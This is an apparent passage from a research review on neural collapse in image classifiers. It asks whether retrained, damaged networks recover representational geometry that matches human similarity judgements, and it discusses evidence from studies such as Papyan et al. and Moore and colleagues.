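The equal spacing of classes is not just a prediction about linear networks. Developers often continue to train a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed this phase in three architectures and seven image collections. In the layer before the output, the training images of each class converged on their average, called the class mean. The class means also moved towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles between them. If *C* is the number of classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from that centre, approaches

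−1/(C − 1)

If *C* vectors of length 1, one for each class, add up to zero and every pair is separated by the same angle θ, then expanding the squared length of their sum gives 0 = C + C(C − 1)cos θ, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The cosine is −0.5 for three classes, −0.11 for ten and −0.001 for 1,000.

After complete collapse, the representation would no longer contain the graded similarities that people report. A linear probe could still move the class means to match people's judgements. But the similarities would then come entirely from the judgements used to fit the probe, so it could not predict judgements about classes left out of the fitting.

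Researchers disagree about how far real networks collapse. Exact collapse requires balanced classes and at least *C* − 1 units in the layer, and according to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), standard training does not enforce it. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found only moderate convergence on ImageNet. When trained with mirrored copies of the photographs, a 152-layer ResNet neither reached perfect training accuracy nor collapsed. Papyan and colleagues had trained without altered copies, which may explain part of the difference. In *Hypernym Bias*, the class means still reflected broad categories in the final epoch, although this structure gradually weakened. According to the paper, a larger network trained for longer should collapse fully.

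Other studies also found that some spread remains within classes. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the spread within ImageNet classes was still about a third of the length of the class mean. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within classes during a standard training run on two image and two text data sets, and the spread had not vanished after more than three times as many steps.

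Finer structure can also survive inside an apparently collapsed class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet on the five labels until its representations collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still contained two smaller ones. The team separated these without using the original labels, then used them to train a linear classifier, which reached more than 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten classes. The structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs.

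This is strong evidence that the information survives, but weaker evidence that the distances remain human-like. The differences within a merged class were small compared with those between classes, so they would have little influence on a zero-shot score. Some merged classes blended together when they were naturally similar. A network trained on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 mixed up bicycles with motorcycles, though it kept both apart from buses and trains. The hidden structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, the architecture that Moore and colleagues damaged.

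Graded similarity may also be strongest partway through training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) used classes that shared two, one or none of their underlying attributes. The networks' representations first came to reflect the number of shared attributes. Later this pattern weakened and the representations moved towards equal spacing, especially in larger models.

### When alignment should return

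A network that starts retraining close to its old weights should regain most of its old geometry, along with any alignment it had with human judgements. Closeness here is measured in weights rather than accuracy, because a small change in weights can destroy accuracy. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Moore and colleagues' networks regained most of their original geometry when retrained after the first round of damage, which had reduced accuracy to chance, but did not measurably regain it once more than 95 per cent of the weights had been removed. In GPT-2-small, where the corruption altered weights without removing any, the original attention heads resumed their previous functions.

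Neither study used human judgements. Moore and colleagues also held the removed weights at zero, which rules out many solutions, possibly including the original one. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could set the same weights to zero in two copies of a network, then let those weights change during retraining in only one copy. The theory predicts that the geometry will recover better in that copy.

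The first-round results are also relevant to collapse. About a tenth of the pairs of CIFAR-10 test images share a class. If the healthy and retrained networks agreed only that images of the same class are closer than images of different classes, and otherwise ordered the pairs independently, Kendall's τ would be about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The retrained networks reached 0.78, so they must have recovered much more than the division into classes. It is unknown whether they recovered the part that resembled human judgements.

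If collapse matters, alignment should peak during retraining and then decline as the network becomes more confident on its training images. The closest evidence comes from networks trained from scratch. Their agreement with human judgements of distorted patches peaked early and then fell, but a proxy for conceptual similarity dipped only slightly before levelling off. Testing the prediction would require measuring alignment at several points during retraining, continuing well after accuracy has recovered.

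Alignment should return more reliably if the training objective rewards graded similarity, because the error then depends on the distances or on targets that contain them. This condition has the best support, though only for undamaged networks. AligNet gave a human-like geometry even to a network that started from random weights, so remnants of an earlier geometry are not essential. Networks trained on a few broad classes also matched people better than those trained on 1,000 classes, which fits the theory, in which labels help determine the geometry.

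Jarvis and colleagues come closest to a test on damaged networks. Their targets listed each object's features, so related objects had similar targets. Relearning preserved the broad distinctions almost perfectly, but they compared the networks with the hierarchy they had built into the task, not with people's judgements.

Pressure for robustness is the least tested condition. The theory predicts that retraining with weight noise or weight decay will make the final geometry depend less on the damage. Nobody seems to have checked this against human judgements, and retraining on ordinary labels might produce equally spaced classes.

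Existing studies of robustness don't settle the matter, because they mostly concern robustness to changes in the inputs. Adversarial fine-tuning improved agreement with perceptual judgements, whereas in linear networks robustness to input noise does not determine the geometry of the representation. These results are compatible. The FARE method penalises changes in the representation itself, so its loss depends directly on the hidden layer. TeCoA penalises only wrong labels, and its success suggests that resistance to deliberate attacks constrains non-linear networks in ways the linear theory doesn't capture.

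When Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues randomly switched off units during training, both accuracy and perceptual agreement fell. This is at most weak evidence against the prediction, because the experiment used intact networks and distorted image patches, and switching off units differs from adding noise to weights.

When recovery is incomplete, comparing zero-shot and probe scores would show whether retraining has only stretched the old representation or has failed to restore some of its information. Moore and colleagues' heavily damaged full network recovered its Brain-Score, which might suggest stretching because Brain-Score is also a fitted measure. But Brain-Score measures how well a network predicts brain recordings, so the question remains open for human judgements.
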